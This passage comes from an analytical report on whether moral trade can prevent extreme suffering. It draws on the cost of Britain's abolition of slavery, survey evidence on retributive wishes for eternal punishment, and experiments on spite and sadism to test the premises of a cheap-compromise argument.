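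Surveillance has the same limitation. A ruler who knows who his opponents are can bribe them, but he can also torture them. Evidence from civil wars suggests that better information often makes violence easier. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues, whose work Kalyvas also reviews, argue that Israel used selective violence in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions because it had good information. But such studies mostly measure wartime killings, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a government at peace would torture less if it could watch everyone.

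Bribery has a better record as a substitute for violence. The historian Rana Mitter found that the Japanese occupiers of Manchuria used violence as one method among several, and preferred to win people over when they could. Davenport lists paying people off as an alternative to force, and suggests that democracy may reduce repression because citizens who believe in the system don't need to be coerced. But a ruler probably most wants to break the opponents who can't be bribed.

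### What Britain paid to end slavery

Britain's Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its West Indian colonies and pay their owners £20 million in compensation. The British navy spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and estimate what it cost Britain from 1808 to 1867.

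| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23% |
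| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The separate figures add up to 1.95 percent, which exceeds the published total by exactly the figure for exports to West Africa. Those exports may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. By the published total, Britain gave up slightly more than one year's national income over the sixty years. The compensation was about a twentieth of this, and most of the rest was lost trade. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

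Whether 1.78 percent is cheap depends on the comparison. It is close to the 2 percent loss that a very weak group couldn't have persuaded someone with linear values to accept in the earlier example. It is also nearly eight times the share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The figure is an average, and the losses fell unevenly. West Indian sugar alone had been worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income, and sugar output there fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban on the slave trade.

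The cost was so high partly because Britain acted alone. Over those 35 years, sugar production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Slave traders also switched to the flags of countries whose ships the Royal Navy couldn't search, and an average of 525,000 slaves per decade still crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Much of what Britain lost went to its competitors, so the world lost less than Britain did. A ban that every slave-trading country joined would have given its competitors a much smaller advantage, but Britain spent decades trying to bribe, persuade and coerce the other countries into joining one. Brazil gave in only after Britain attacked slave ships in its harbours in 1850.

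Britain had also tried narrower measures, but abolitionists found that neither protective regulations nor the end of slave imports made the planters treat their slaves any better. They came to believe that they would have to end slavery itself, which meant taking away much more of what the planters wanted. If preventing the worst suffering required little sacrifice, it should have been possible to stop the worst treatment of slaves and leave the plantations otherwise unchanged.

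Moral trade probably doesn't explain why Britain paid, either. Kaufmann and Pape say that the committed abolitionists in Parliament wouldn't compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. Politicians helped them anyway, to gain legitimacy from a popular cause. Protestants outside the Church of England formed the core of the movement, and after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters, more than enough to decide a close election. Their main aim was to cleanse British society of sin. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that hardly any society would pay so much purely out of concern for foreigners. This is a problem for premise 3, that someone with resources will care enough to pay.

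Recent work gives more weight to principle. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. The study found that members of Parliament supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. The two accounts are compatible, since voters who hated slavery would have elected politicians who did too. But the patrols were among the cheapest parts of the campaign. All the costs of suppression together came to 0.05 percent of national income, so votes to keep funding the patrols don't show that members would knowingly have accepted the campaign's full cost of 1.78 percent.

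The £20 million was also more than the owners' political strength would have won them. By 1833, they could count on only 12 to 19 members of the House of Commons, and a large majority supported emancipation, so they had little chance of keeping slavery and little to bargain with. Most abolitionists opposed paying them anything, because they believed that nobody can rightfully own a person. But even the reformed Parliament consisted largely of upper-class men, who didn't want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation.

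The people who had been enslaved received no compensation. The 1833 act also required them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years, so their forced labour became part of the owners' compensation. The owners treated them no better than before. Campaigners protested that the country had paid its £20 million and still had slavery, and after more petitions and public meetings, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

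## Values that call for suffering as punishment

A ruler who tortures to stay in power might stop if he found something else that worked as well. Someone who thinks a wrongdoer deserves to suffer can't accept a substitute so easily, because they think justice requires the suffering itself. If they want the suffering to be extreme and have the power to inflict it, then premise 2 is false, because a powerful party does value the suffering itself.

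### Retributivism and its limits

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good in itself, even if it prevents no further crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) sets out three principles: people who commit serious wrongs deserve proportionate punishment, it is right or intrinsically good for a legitimate punisher to impose it, and nobody may punish people who don't deserve it or punish wrongdoers more than they deserve.

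The last principle commits retributivists to opposing a good deal of cruelty, such as boiling a thief alive or torturing someone who had done nothing. How much it rules out depends on what "proportion" means. It may mean only that worse crimes get heavier penalties, in which case a scale running from a small fine to thirty years in a decent prison would satisfy it. But some people think a punishment should match the crime, so that a man who tortured others deserves torture. They want extreme suffering, though only for a few people and for a limited time.

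David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, think most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. Ideological fanaticism could remove both limits. They use the term for a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. A fanatic may think that everybody outside the faith or the party deserves punishment and that no punishment would be too much.

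The essay's historical examples include the Nazi concentration camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison Tuol Sleng. The suffering there often seems to have exceeded what deterrence or interrogation required, which the authors take as a sign of retributive motives. This is weak evidence, since guards who enjoyed cruelty, or rulers who overestimated how much terror they needed, could also have caused the excess.

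### How people choose punishments

Psychologists have tested what ordinary people want from punishment by changing the details of a crime and seeing which changes affect the sentence. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. Their participants (54 university students in the first of two experiments) gave harsher punishments for more serious offences. The risk of reoffending made no difference, although it should have mattered a lot to anyone mainly trying to keep dangerous people locked up.

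Two years later, *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) did the same for deterrence. If the aim is to deter, crimes that are hard to detect need heavier penalties, because a potential offender will discount the penalty by the chance of escaping it. The 336 participants in the first study responded strongly to how serious the offence was, but not to how likely the police were to detect it or how common it was. The 351 participants in another study said they strongly preferred deterrence as a theory of punishment, but the sentences they then chose seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

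Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, reports a similar gap between what people say and what they do. When Carlsmith had 42 students choose what to find out about a crime before sentencing, they were most interested in information relevant to retribution.

These experiments used imaginary offenders, and some of the samples were small. Participants may also have copied real criminal sentences, which generally rise with the seriousness of the crime. The results support the claim that ordinary people's judgments are partly retributive, but they don't show that these people want anyone to suffer extremely. They do suggest a practical problem for bargaining. Voters might reject milder prisons even if a reformer offered a better deterrent in exchange, although many of them say they want deterrence.

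Beliefs about the afterlife may matter too. *Hell to Pay* (2016) found that, in a national sample of Americans, people who believed in the existence and power of Satan and hell tended to favor harsher punishment, including the death penalty.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues asked directly about unlimited punishment in a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept 1,084 participants for analysis, all of whom had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, given a valid age and passed a consistency test. For that test, the researchers compared answers to two questions shown on separate pages: what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever. They dropped anyone whose two answers totaled more than 110 percent.

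Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- "Create hell": if there were no hell, or it ceased to exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- "Would create system": the participant would, if able, create a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- "Want system": the world should have a system of this kind.

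To count under the strict measure, participants had to agree with a statement and choose "forever", the last of eleven options, when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain. They also had to say that at least 1 percent of humanity, roughly 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
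| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all participants thought that at least 1 percent of people deserve eternal pain, and a quarter put the figure at 7 percent or higher. Religion can't be the whole explanation, because most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

The authors warn against taking these numbers at face value. Many people gave inconsistent answers, especially outside the West. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with "create hell", but 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met the full measure. Pakistan was also the least reliable sample, with 13 percent passing the checks. Professional translators worked on the questions, but the wording may still have meant different things in different languages.

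The samples also did not represent the countries they came from. Among Americans recruited through one online platform, 39 percent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on another, which is much closer to the national figure. Online participants often rush, and the authors suspect that some treated the questions as a chance to condemn evil people. The six samples averaged only about 180 people each after filtering, so differences of a few points between countries could be due to chance.

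Careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of these answers. Someone answering at random would meet the strict measure for a given statement only about 4 percent of the time. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers said that the share of people meeting it was similar even without any of the attention checks. But attentive people can still give answers they would never act on.

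The survey also doesn't fully show why people agreed. The authors suggest that some may have seen hell as a deterrent. These people would value the suffering as a means, like the rulers and generals in the previous section, and might accept another way of making people behave. Agreement with "create hell" correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several items measuring fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), but correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

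If even half of the respondents who met the measure answered sincerely, premise 2 is false for a sizeable minority of people. It might still be nearly true for powerful people. Althaus and colleagues identify only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. But people who want eternal punishment live in all six countries surveyed, and such a person could come to power in a much richer state. The survey didn't measure whether they would give up the punishment in exchange for something else.

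### Whether fanatics would trade

The essay argues that fanatics would mostly refuse to bargain. They see compromise as a betrayal of what they hold sacred, and what they want often leaves no room for other people's values. No arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, for example. The authors expect sadists and other malevolent people to be easier to make a deal with, because they tend to be self-centred and opportunistic.

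Althaus had earlier drawn a different distinction in the discussion of a post called *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, between selfish people and people who value suffering, whether from sadism or retributivism. Altruists could pay a selfish AI developer to use less painful training methods, much as in Tomasik's deal over algorithms, but Althaus thought trading with someone who wanted the suffering would be much harder.

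A reader of the 2026 essay objected that wild animals already suffer far more than the victims of any ideology have, and asked why a wish to kill outsiders should have more influence on the long-term future than a wish to preserve nature for its beauty. One of the authors replied that people who love nature don't want the suffering in it. They might accept a version without suffering if they were offered enough in return and the change was made in a way that didn't offend them, though they would probably dislike the use of tiny machines to make it. The author wrote that fanatics, by contrast, won't trade or compromise.

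This reply combines two differences that don't always go together, whether people want the suffering itself and whether they would trade what they want for something else. Some nature lovers would refuse every offer, and the author allowed that there could be "ecological fanaticism". Many British abolitionists, who wanted less suffering, objected on principle to paying slave owners anything. Conversely, many people who believe in deserved punishment give some of it up. Prosecutors accept lighter sentences in return for guilty pleas, and after apartheid South Africa offered amnesty to perpetrators who fully disclosed their political crimes.

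Fanatics do make some deals, but two examples from Althaus and colleagues don't show that a fanatic would agree to spare the people he most wants to punish. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, but they were dividing up territory. Japan's government had treated surrender as unthinkable and surrendered after the second atomic bomb, when the country was facing destruction. Althaus and colleagues also point out that fanatical movements contain many conformists and opportunists.

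### What a retributivist would accept

Suppose a retributivist, R, would accept 30 or more to give up the extreme punishment of one prisoner, and B would pay up to 100 to prevent it. Any price from 30 to 100 suits them both, and splitting the gains equally would set it at 65. So a deal is possible even though premise 2 is false.

However, this deal is less promising than buying out a farmer. Better technology could let the farmer produce the same food without the suffering, which would lower his price almost to nothing. R's price would stay at 30, and technology might let R punish many more people. Sparing a million of them at 65 each would cost B 65 million.

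Money may also be the wrong thing to offer, because R could spend it on punishing somebody else. B might do better to offer more convictions in exchange for milder punishments. Suppose the courts convict 40 of every 100 murderers and punish each with a severity of 10, which R counts as 400 units of justice. B offers to pay for better detectives if the courts reduce the severity to 5, which is below the level of extreme suffering. If the courts then convict 90 of every 100, R counts 450 units. R thinks the world has become more just, and B has prevented the worst suffering, without either changing their mind. This is a moral trade much like Victoria and Paul's.

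This works only if R is willing to add up justice in this way. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry described deserved punishment as intrinsically good, and goods can be weighed against each other. The 2026 revision describes it as "morally right or intrinsically good". Someone who thinks punishing is right, in the sense of being a duty, may refuse to trade away a punishment for the same reason an honest judge refuses to sell a verdict.

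A retributivist, R, might refuse to give up a deserved punishment for any amount of other goods. If another party, B, gives the same absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering, the two can trade only because they care about different things. R cares about punishing the guilty and is indifferent to farm animals, so R might help to spare a million animals if B stopped protecting a hundred prisoners from torture. B could favour the deal, since far fewer beings would suffer. But the deal would make the torture of those prisoners certain, so it leads away from a ban on extreme suffering.

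Persuasion might work on some people who would refuse any bargain. Althaus and colleagues stress that Christianity and Islam reserve the judgment of souls for God, and that most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. A believer who came to share this view could oppose building one and still think that the wicked deserve to suffer. They wouldn't see their opposition as a concession, so they would need nothing in return.

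The suffering could also be faked. A figure that looks exactly like the condemned man could scream convincingly but feel nothing, while the real man lives unharmed somewhere else. This might be enough for a government that wants to deter crime, as long as the public doesn't find out. It might also satisfy a crowd that mainly wants to see the crime condemned.

The figure wouldn't satisfy a retributivist who knew it didn't suffer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that punishment is meant to be a burden, while taxes are a burden only incidentally, and that retributivists justify punishment as deserved suffering. A retributivist who accepts a punishment without suffering therefore gets only a performance, whereas a nature lover who accepts a forest without suffering still gets a forest. B could try to trick R with the figure, but that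 would be fraud rather than trade, and it would work only until R found out.

### Dividing territory

People who can't agree on how to live can sometimes divide the land and each live in their own way. In 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested dividing the universe in the same way, by giving each of about ten billion people an equal share and letting them trade. Althaus and colleagues quote the suggestion and think MacAskill has since become more pessimistic about such proposals.

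Dividing territory is a good solution to many disagreements, but it works less well for people who want to rule out extreme suffering. If a punitive group gets 1 percent of the territory, everyone else can do what they like with the other 99 percent, but those who want to rule out extreme suffering don't get 99 percent of what they want. The authors warn that fanatics with 1 percent of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. Even 1 percent of our galaxy contains at least a billion stars.

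Division can also make such suffering more likely. Suppose the punitive group would get 1 percent of the territory under a deal, and would have a 1 percent chance of winning all of it without one. If the suffering it causes is proportional to the territory it controls, the expected amount is the same either way. But the deal raises the chance that the group has somewhere to punish people from 1 percent to 100 percent. A war would cause suffering of its own, so division might still be the better choice, but it wouldn't rule out extreme suffering.

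The parties could instead divide the territory and ban extreme suffering in all of it. Althaus and colleagues propose a similar ban, a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They would include it in a future constitution for space, perhaps as the most important provision. What would the punitive group want in return?

Suppose the group values controlling everything, with freedom to punish, at 100 points, and values smaller territories in proportion. Its 1 percent chance of winning is then worth 1 point, so it will accept a ban on punishment only if the territory it would get is worth at least 1 point without punishment. Whether it is depends on how much the group cares about things other than punishment.

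| Value to the group of controlling everything under a ban | Smallest share it would accept with the ban |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0 | No share is enough |

In the first row, the others can get a complete ban by giving up only one more percent of the territory than they would have given up anyway. In the last row, the group wants nothing except punishment, so it won't agree to a ban for any amount of territory.

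The others could then try to impose the ban, since they hold nearly all the power, but the paper gives reasons why they might not. Defence may be much easier than attack in space, and today North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, deters intervention partly through the damage it could do. People also value national sovereignty, and may care too little about distant victims to go to war for them.

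Voting on common rules for the whole territory would be safer than giving each group full control of its own part, because the majority could outvote the punitive group. But the punitive group could still use its votes to bargain for harmful concessions. If the majority cared only slightly about the victims, it might allow some extreme punishment in return for votes on a matter it cared about more, a trade that would benefit both groups at the victims' expense.

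Borders would at least separate the group from many of the people it wants to punish. A sincere retributivist with no wrongdoers within reach has nobody to punish, so a guaranteed right to leave could prevent a lot of suffering. But the most oppressive regimes have stopped people from leaving, and fanatical movements can find new enemies among their own members, as Mao's did in the Cultural Revolution. A right to leave would also do little to protect a prisoner who existed only as a program on the group's computers.

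## Spite and sadism: wanting others to be harmed

People can want others harmed without thinking the harm is deserved. They may dislike a neighbour, resent a richer colleague or enjoy watching someone in pain. Premise 2 of the cheap-compromise argument is that no powerful party values the suffering itself, and only some of these people value it in that way.

### Four motives for harm

Suppose Karl wants something bad to happen to Lena. A bank error then wipes out a tenth of her savings. Lena is rich, never notices and doesn't suffer at all. Whether Karl is satisfied depends on his motive:

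- Spite is a willingness to pay to make another person worse off. If Karl is spiteful, he is satisfied, because Lena has less than before.
- Sadism is a preference for others' suffering for its own sake. If Karl is a sadist, he has gained nothing, because Lena feels fine.
- If Karl is envious, he is glad that the gap between them has narrowed, but getting richer himself might have pleased him just as much.
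- If he wants revenge, the loss satisfies him only if Lena once wronged him, and he may also want her to know why it happened.

The forum post *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* distinguishes spite from sadism in a similar way: a spiteful agent wants to frustrate the victim's desires, while a sadist wants the victim to suffer. The post also counts people who want suffering because they think it is deserved as sadists, whereas this report treats them as retributivists. It suggests that signs of sadism without spite include hurting people who consent to it and insisting on seeing the suffering instead of just knowing that the victim has lost something.

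Spite and sadism often go together in practice. The post cites surveys in which people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and argues that most human acts that look spiteful are meant to make the victim feel bad. Still, a purely spiteful person could accept a ban on extreme suffering fairly easily, since it would leave him free to make his enemies poorer, while a sadist would have to give up some of what he wants.

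### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have mostly studied spite by letting people destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. They all gambled with money from the experimenters, but the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet received bigger allowances and an extra gift. These two ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Each person could then anonymously destroy the others' money. Depending on the session, destroying a pound cost them 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, and they couldn't gain any money by it.

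About 62 percent of participants burned some money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop most of the burning. People burned less at that price, but they were about as likely to burn something, and they spent nearly 15 percent of their own earnings to do so.

Much of this was probably motivated by envy or resentment. Richer players lost more, and the disadvantaged players especially targeted money that others had received as a gift. Some of the advantaged players, including one who wrote of the others, "I fried them first", attacked first because they expected to be attacked.

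*Fear the evil eye* describes another experiment, which removed the reason to strike first. Everybody made a decision, but only one randomly chosen person's decision took effect, so that person could not lose money to anyone else. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they destroyed about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove envy as well. They paid 40 students to rate magazine advertisements in anonymous pairs, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same amount. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions when their partner could see what they had done. In another version, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student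 was responsible, and the figure rose to 39.4 percent.

These rates are rough because they come from only 20 pairs across both versions. They also don't show that anyone would have paid to destroy money, since destruction was free. But the same pattern appeared in a later experiment by Abbink and Herrmann, in which players met only once and had to pay to destroy money. About 26 percent did so when they could hide it and 10 percent when they couldn't. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this experiment and many others like it.

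### Fear of being hit first

In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, more than half of those who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same to them. To find out how much destruction comes from this fear, researchers can let only one player destroy money. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments that did so, with mixed results. In one, 78 percent of pairings ended in destruction when both players could strike, and none did when only one could. In another, about half of the players struck when both could, and 4 percent did when only one could. When players there could defend themselves instead, most of those who had struck before chose to defend. In the other two, 11 and 15.5 percent of people destroyed money even though nobody could harm them.

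People who attack out of fear don't want the other side to suffer, so they are not a problem for premise 2. They would be happy with a deal in which both sides disarm, but only if they could trust it, so they are a problem for premise 5, that parties can make and keep deals. The 11 to 15.5 percent are better evidence of a wish to harm, although destruction was free in the experiment that found 11 percent.

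*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with a total of 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed others' income about 30 percent of the time when they could, and destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum possible. The researchers found no sign that journals had favoured studies with high rates. But the average covers very different games, including many in which players had reason to be afraid or angry. In games built around feuds, people chose to do harm 60 percent of the time. Fair procedures made destruction less common. Having other people watch seemed to do so too, though this finding is less certain.

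People may be more spiteful in groups than alone. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 people, which Jeon and Mago also review, the rate of destruction rose from about 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as a group and nobody could trace the choice to any one member. It fell again when members had to justify themselves to each other. Committees, armies and governments make many of the decisions that could cause extreme suffering, so a rate measured in people acting alone may understate how often spite would affect those decisions.

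### Punishing people who cooperate

Revenge can lead people to harm those who have been helping them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from any of them.

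In every city, people punished freeloaders. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, sometimes as harshly as they punished freeloaders. This was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. People contributed less where it was common. Average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens across cities.

Revenge partly explains why players punished cooperators. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, although the effect was clear in only about half of the cities. The game didn't reveal who had punished whom, but players had reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of cooperators in countries with weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation.

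In bargaining, people may therefore turn on a party that offers them something useful if it has also tried to correct their behaviour. Campaigners against cruelty often do both. But such a grudge comes from what someone has done, so it could fade if the campaigners stopped punishing people and offered deals instead.

### Everyday sadism

None of these experiments shows that people wanted anyone to suffer, since the victims only lost money. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for sadism more directly. In their first study, 71 psychology students chose between four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching sound. A hidden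 barrier kept the bugs safe.

About 27 percent chose to kill the bugs, and another 27 percent chose to help. Those who had agreed more with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose killing. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported much more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't. The link between sadism and job choice was weak, though, and was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs. The jobs on offer also make it hard to say how common sadism is, because some people may just have preferred killing bugs to cleaning toilets.

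In the second study, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Whenever they won, they could send the opponent a blast of noise, though the opponent never sent one back. Some students could send the noise only if they first counted letters in pages of nonsense text, a deliberately boring task. Those with higher sadism scores chose to do this more often. This comes closer to making a sacrifice to cause someone else discomfort than anything in the money experiments. However, this group had only 39 students, and the result was only marginally significant after Buckels and colleagues adjusted for other traits such as psychopathy.

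### Paying to spare a stranger pain

When the harm is physical pain, most people seem to prefer sparing others to hurting them. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The shocks went either to the person choosing or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

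Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated this result with 63 people, but found that participants were much less willing to take shocks themselves to earn money for someone else. Participants also accepted some offers in which they got money and the stranger got shocks, so money sometimes outweighed their concern for the stranger.

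The people in the Crockett study were not unusually generous overall. According to Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), they were much more selfish when they could give money to charity. A commentary in The Psychologist suggests that physical suffering triggers an empathy that financial losses don't.

If so, the money-burning experiments overstate how many people would want to cause pain. Someone might happily destroy 80 cents of a stranger's earnings and still pay to spare that stranger a shock. The shock experiments support premise 2 for most people, but an average result can't rule out a few who would have chosen the shocks without being paid.

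### What small stakes can show

All of these experiments involved small harms: a few pounds, a few seconds of noise or some painful but safe shocks. No ethical experiment could offer participants the chance to cause extreme suffering, and participants presumably know this. The experiments can show that some ordinary people will do harm without any material gain, and which conditions make this more or less likely, but not how much anyone would give up to see another person in agony.

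In many cases, the wish to harm seems to have been weak. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, 22 percent of participants destroyed money, but nobody did if the players had hugged before the game. In another, people destroyed money less often when they had something else to do, which suggests that some of the destruction came from boredom. People whose wish to harm is this weak would give it up in a bargain for little in return.

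Larger stakes might change the results in either direction. Zizzo and Oswald point out that in another bargaining game, people behave in much the same way whether they are dividing small or large sums. But that comparison involves only money, and torture differs from a lost pound in more than size. Many people who would make someone lose a pound would be horrified by torture.

The experiments could also easily miss rare types of people. If one person in a thousand were a committed sadist, a sample of 71 students would have about a 7 percent chance of including one. Premise 2 depends on what the people in power want, so a single such person could matter more than the other 999. None of the experiments tested whether sadists are more or less likely than others to gain power.

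### When a sadist would sell

Suppose A benefits from making someone suffer and would need a payment of at least s to stop. B would pay up to b to prevent it. A deal is possible only if b is greater than s. If s is 20 and b is 100, splitting the gains equally gives a price of 60. If s is 150 instead, there is no deal. The victim's suffering affects the outcome only through how much B cares about it and can afford to pay.

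Most people in the shock experiments had an s below zero, since they would have paid to prevent a stranger's pain. A sadist's s is above zero and may grow with his wealth. At the highest price, Zizzo and Oswald's participants spent nearly 15 percent of their earnings on burning other people's money. That might be a pound or so for a student, and the same share of a $10 billion fortune would be about $1.5 billion. Nobody knows whether rich people would spend such a share, but even a mild wish to harm others could cost a great deal to buy out if the person who has it has little use for more money.

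B could also try to reduce s by offering a substitute. Buckels and colleagues list violent films and cruel video games among the everyday outlets for sadism. Their bug grinder was also a substitute, since it gave some students pleasure without hurting any bugs, but it worked only because the students didn't know the bugs were unharmed. If convincing fiction gave A 80 percent of the satisfaction that real suffering would, s would fall from 20 to 4. If A insisted on real suffering, s would stay at 20.

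Spite works differently if it is directed at B. Suppose A would pay up to k pounds to make B one pound worse off, and is threatening B's interests in some way that B would pay b to avoid. If B pays A an amount t to stop, A loses the satisfaction of the harm, worth kb. But A gains t in money and a further kt in satisfaction, because the payment itself makes B poorer. A will therefore accept if

t > kb / (1 + k).

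If b is 100 and k is 0.25, A will accept any payment above 20. If k is 9, A will want more than 90. A's minimum price is always less than b, so a deal is possible, but the more spiteful A is, the less B gains from it. The price also rises with how much B cares, so a campaigner who makes it obvious that she finds an animal's pain unbearable will have to pay a spiteful farmer more.

### Exact opposites

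The worst case for bargaining is two parties who want exactly opposite things and care about nothing else that is at stake. Suppose A wants as much suffering as possible, B wants as little as possible, and we score the outcomes so that their points always add up to 100. Their frontier is then a straight line, like the one that would have left Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists with nothing to gain from a deal. If the parties are risk-neutral and fighting wastes no resources, no compromise is better for both than a fight.

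If fighting takes 5 points from each side and both are equally likely to win, both would prefer any deal that gives A between 45 and 55 points. Such a deal would avoid a war, but it would not rule out extreme suffering, because A would still get about half of the suffering it wanted.

Few people are likely to be this single-minded. Most sadists also want money, comfort and safety, which B can offer because B cares much more about preventing suffering. The risk is greatest with a sadist who already has as much of these as they want and can gain only from further suffering.

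### Paying people for cruel wishes

Even when a deal is possible, it rewards A for being a sadist. B gives him 60 for each victim he spares, but gives nothing to someone who would never hurt anyone. A then has more resources, and if he can find new victims, he can ask for another payment. He also has less reason to get rid of his wish to hurt people, because a cure would end his income.

B also can't observe s, so a real sadist with an s of 20 can claim that it is 95 and hold out for nearly everything B would pay. And people with no wish to see others suffer can pretend to have one. Suppose there are ten real sadists, each with one victim, and B would pay up to 1,000 in total to prevent the suffering. B pays the sadists 60 each, or 600 in total. If seven pretenders join them and B can't tell them apart, the total rises to 1,020, and B would do better not to pay anyone.

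B could insist on proof by paying only people who have already hurt someone, but that would give pretenders a reason to hurt someone. Participants in the experiment by Volz and colleagues disliked shocking strangers and still did it for money, so some people might well commit one act of cruelty to qualify for a payment. The scheme would then cause some of the suffering it was supposed to prevent. Someone who does harm only to be paid for stopping is also close to making a threat, which creates other problems.

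A legal ban avoids these incentives. With a ban already in force, as in the earlier example, B would give up nothing, so nobody would gain anything by claiming to be cruel. But a ban needs someone able to enforce it, and a sadist who rules a country may be able to ignore it.

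## Sufferers who cannot bargain: farmed animals and digital minds

In most of the deals described so far, one party causes the suffering, another pays to prevent it, and the victim takes no part. A caged hen has more at stake than anyone else, but she owns nothing and can't make an offer. Premise 3 therefore holds only if other people with resources care enough about the suffering to pay to prevent it.

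### Bargaining by proxy

In bargaining by proxy, someone else negotiates on the sufferer's behalf, so the outcome depends on what the proxy is willing and able to give up, not on how much the sufferer has at stake.

Suppose a farmer keeps 1,000 animals in a cruel system, and a better one would cost him an extra $5,000 a year. If the animals had money and understood the choice, each would pay $100 a year for the better system, or $100,000 in total, which is twenty times the extra cost. A group of advocates would pay $8,000 if they had it, but they can raise only $3,000, so the farmer turns them down and keeps the cruel system.

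Doubling the suffering would raise the animals' loss to $200,000, but the farmer would still turn down the $3,000. With another $3,000, the advocates could make a deal even if the suffering were only half as bad. The slaves Britain freed in 1833 were in much the same position, since Parliament compensated only their owners.

Suppose instead that the farmer had to buy permission from a guardian who counted the animals' loss in full. As with a ban already in force, he couldn't offer enough, so he would have to use the better system. Legal standing can therefore protect a victim even when no advocate could afford to.

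Forethought points out that oppressed groups made much of their progress themselves, through persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day.

### The price of ending cages

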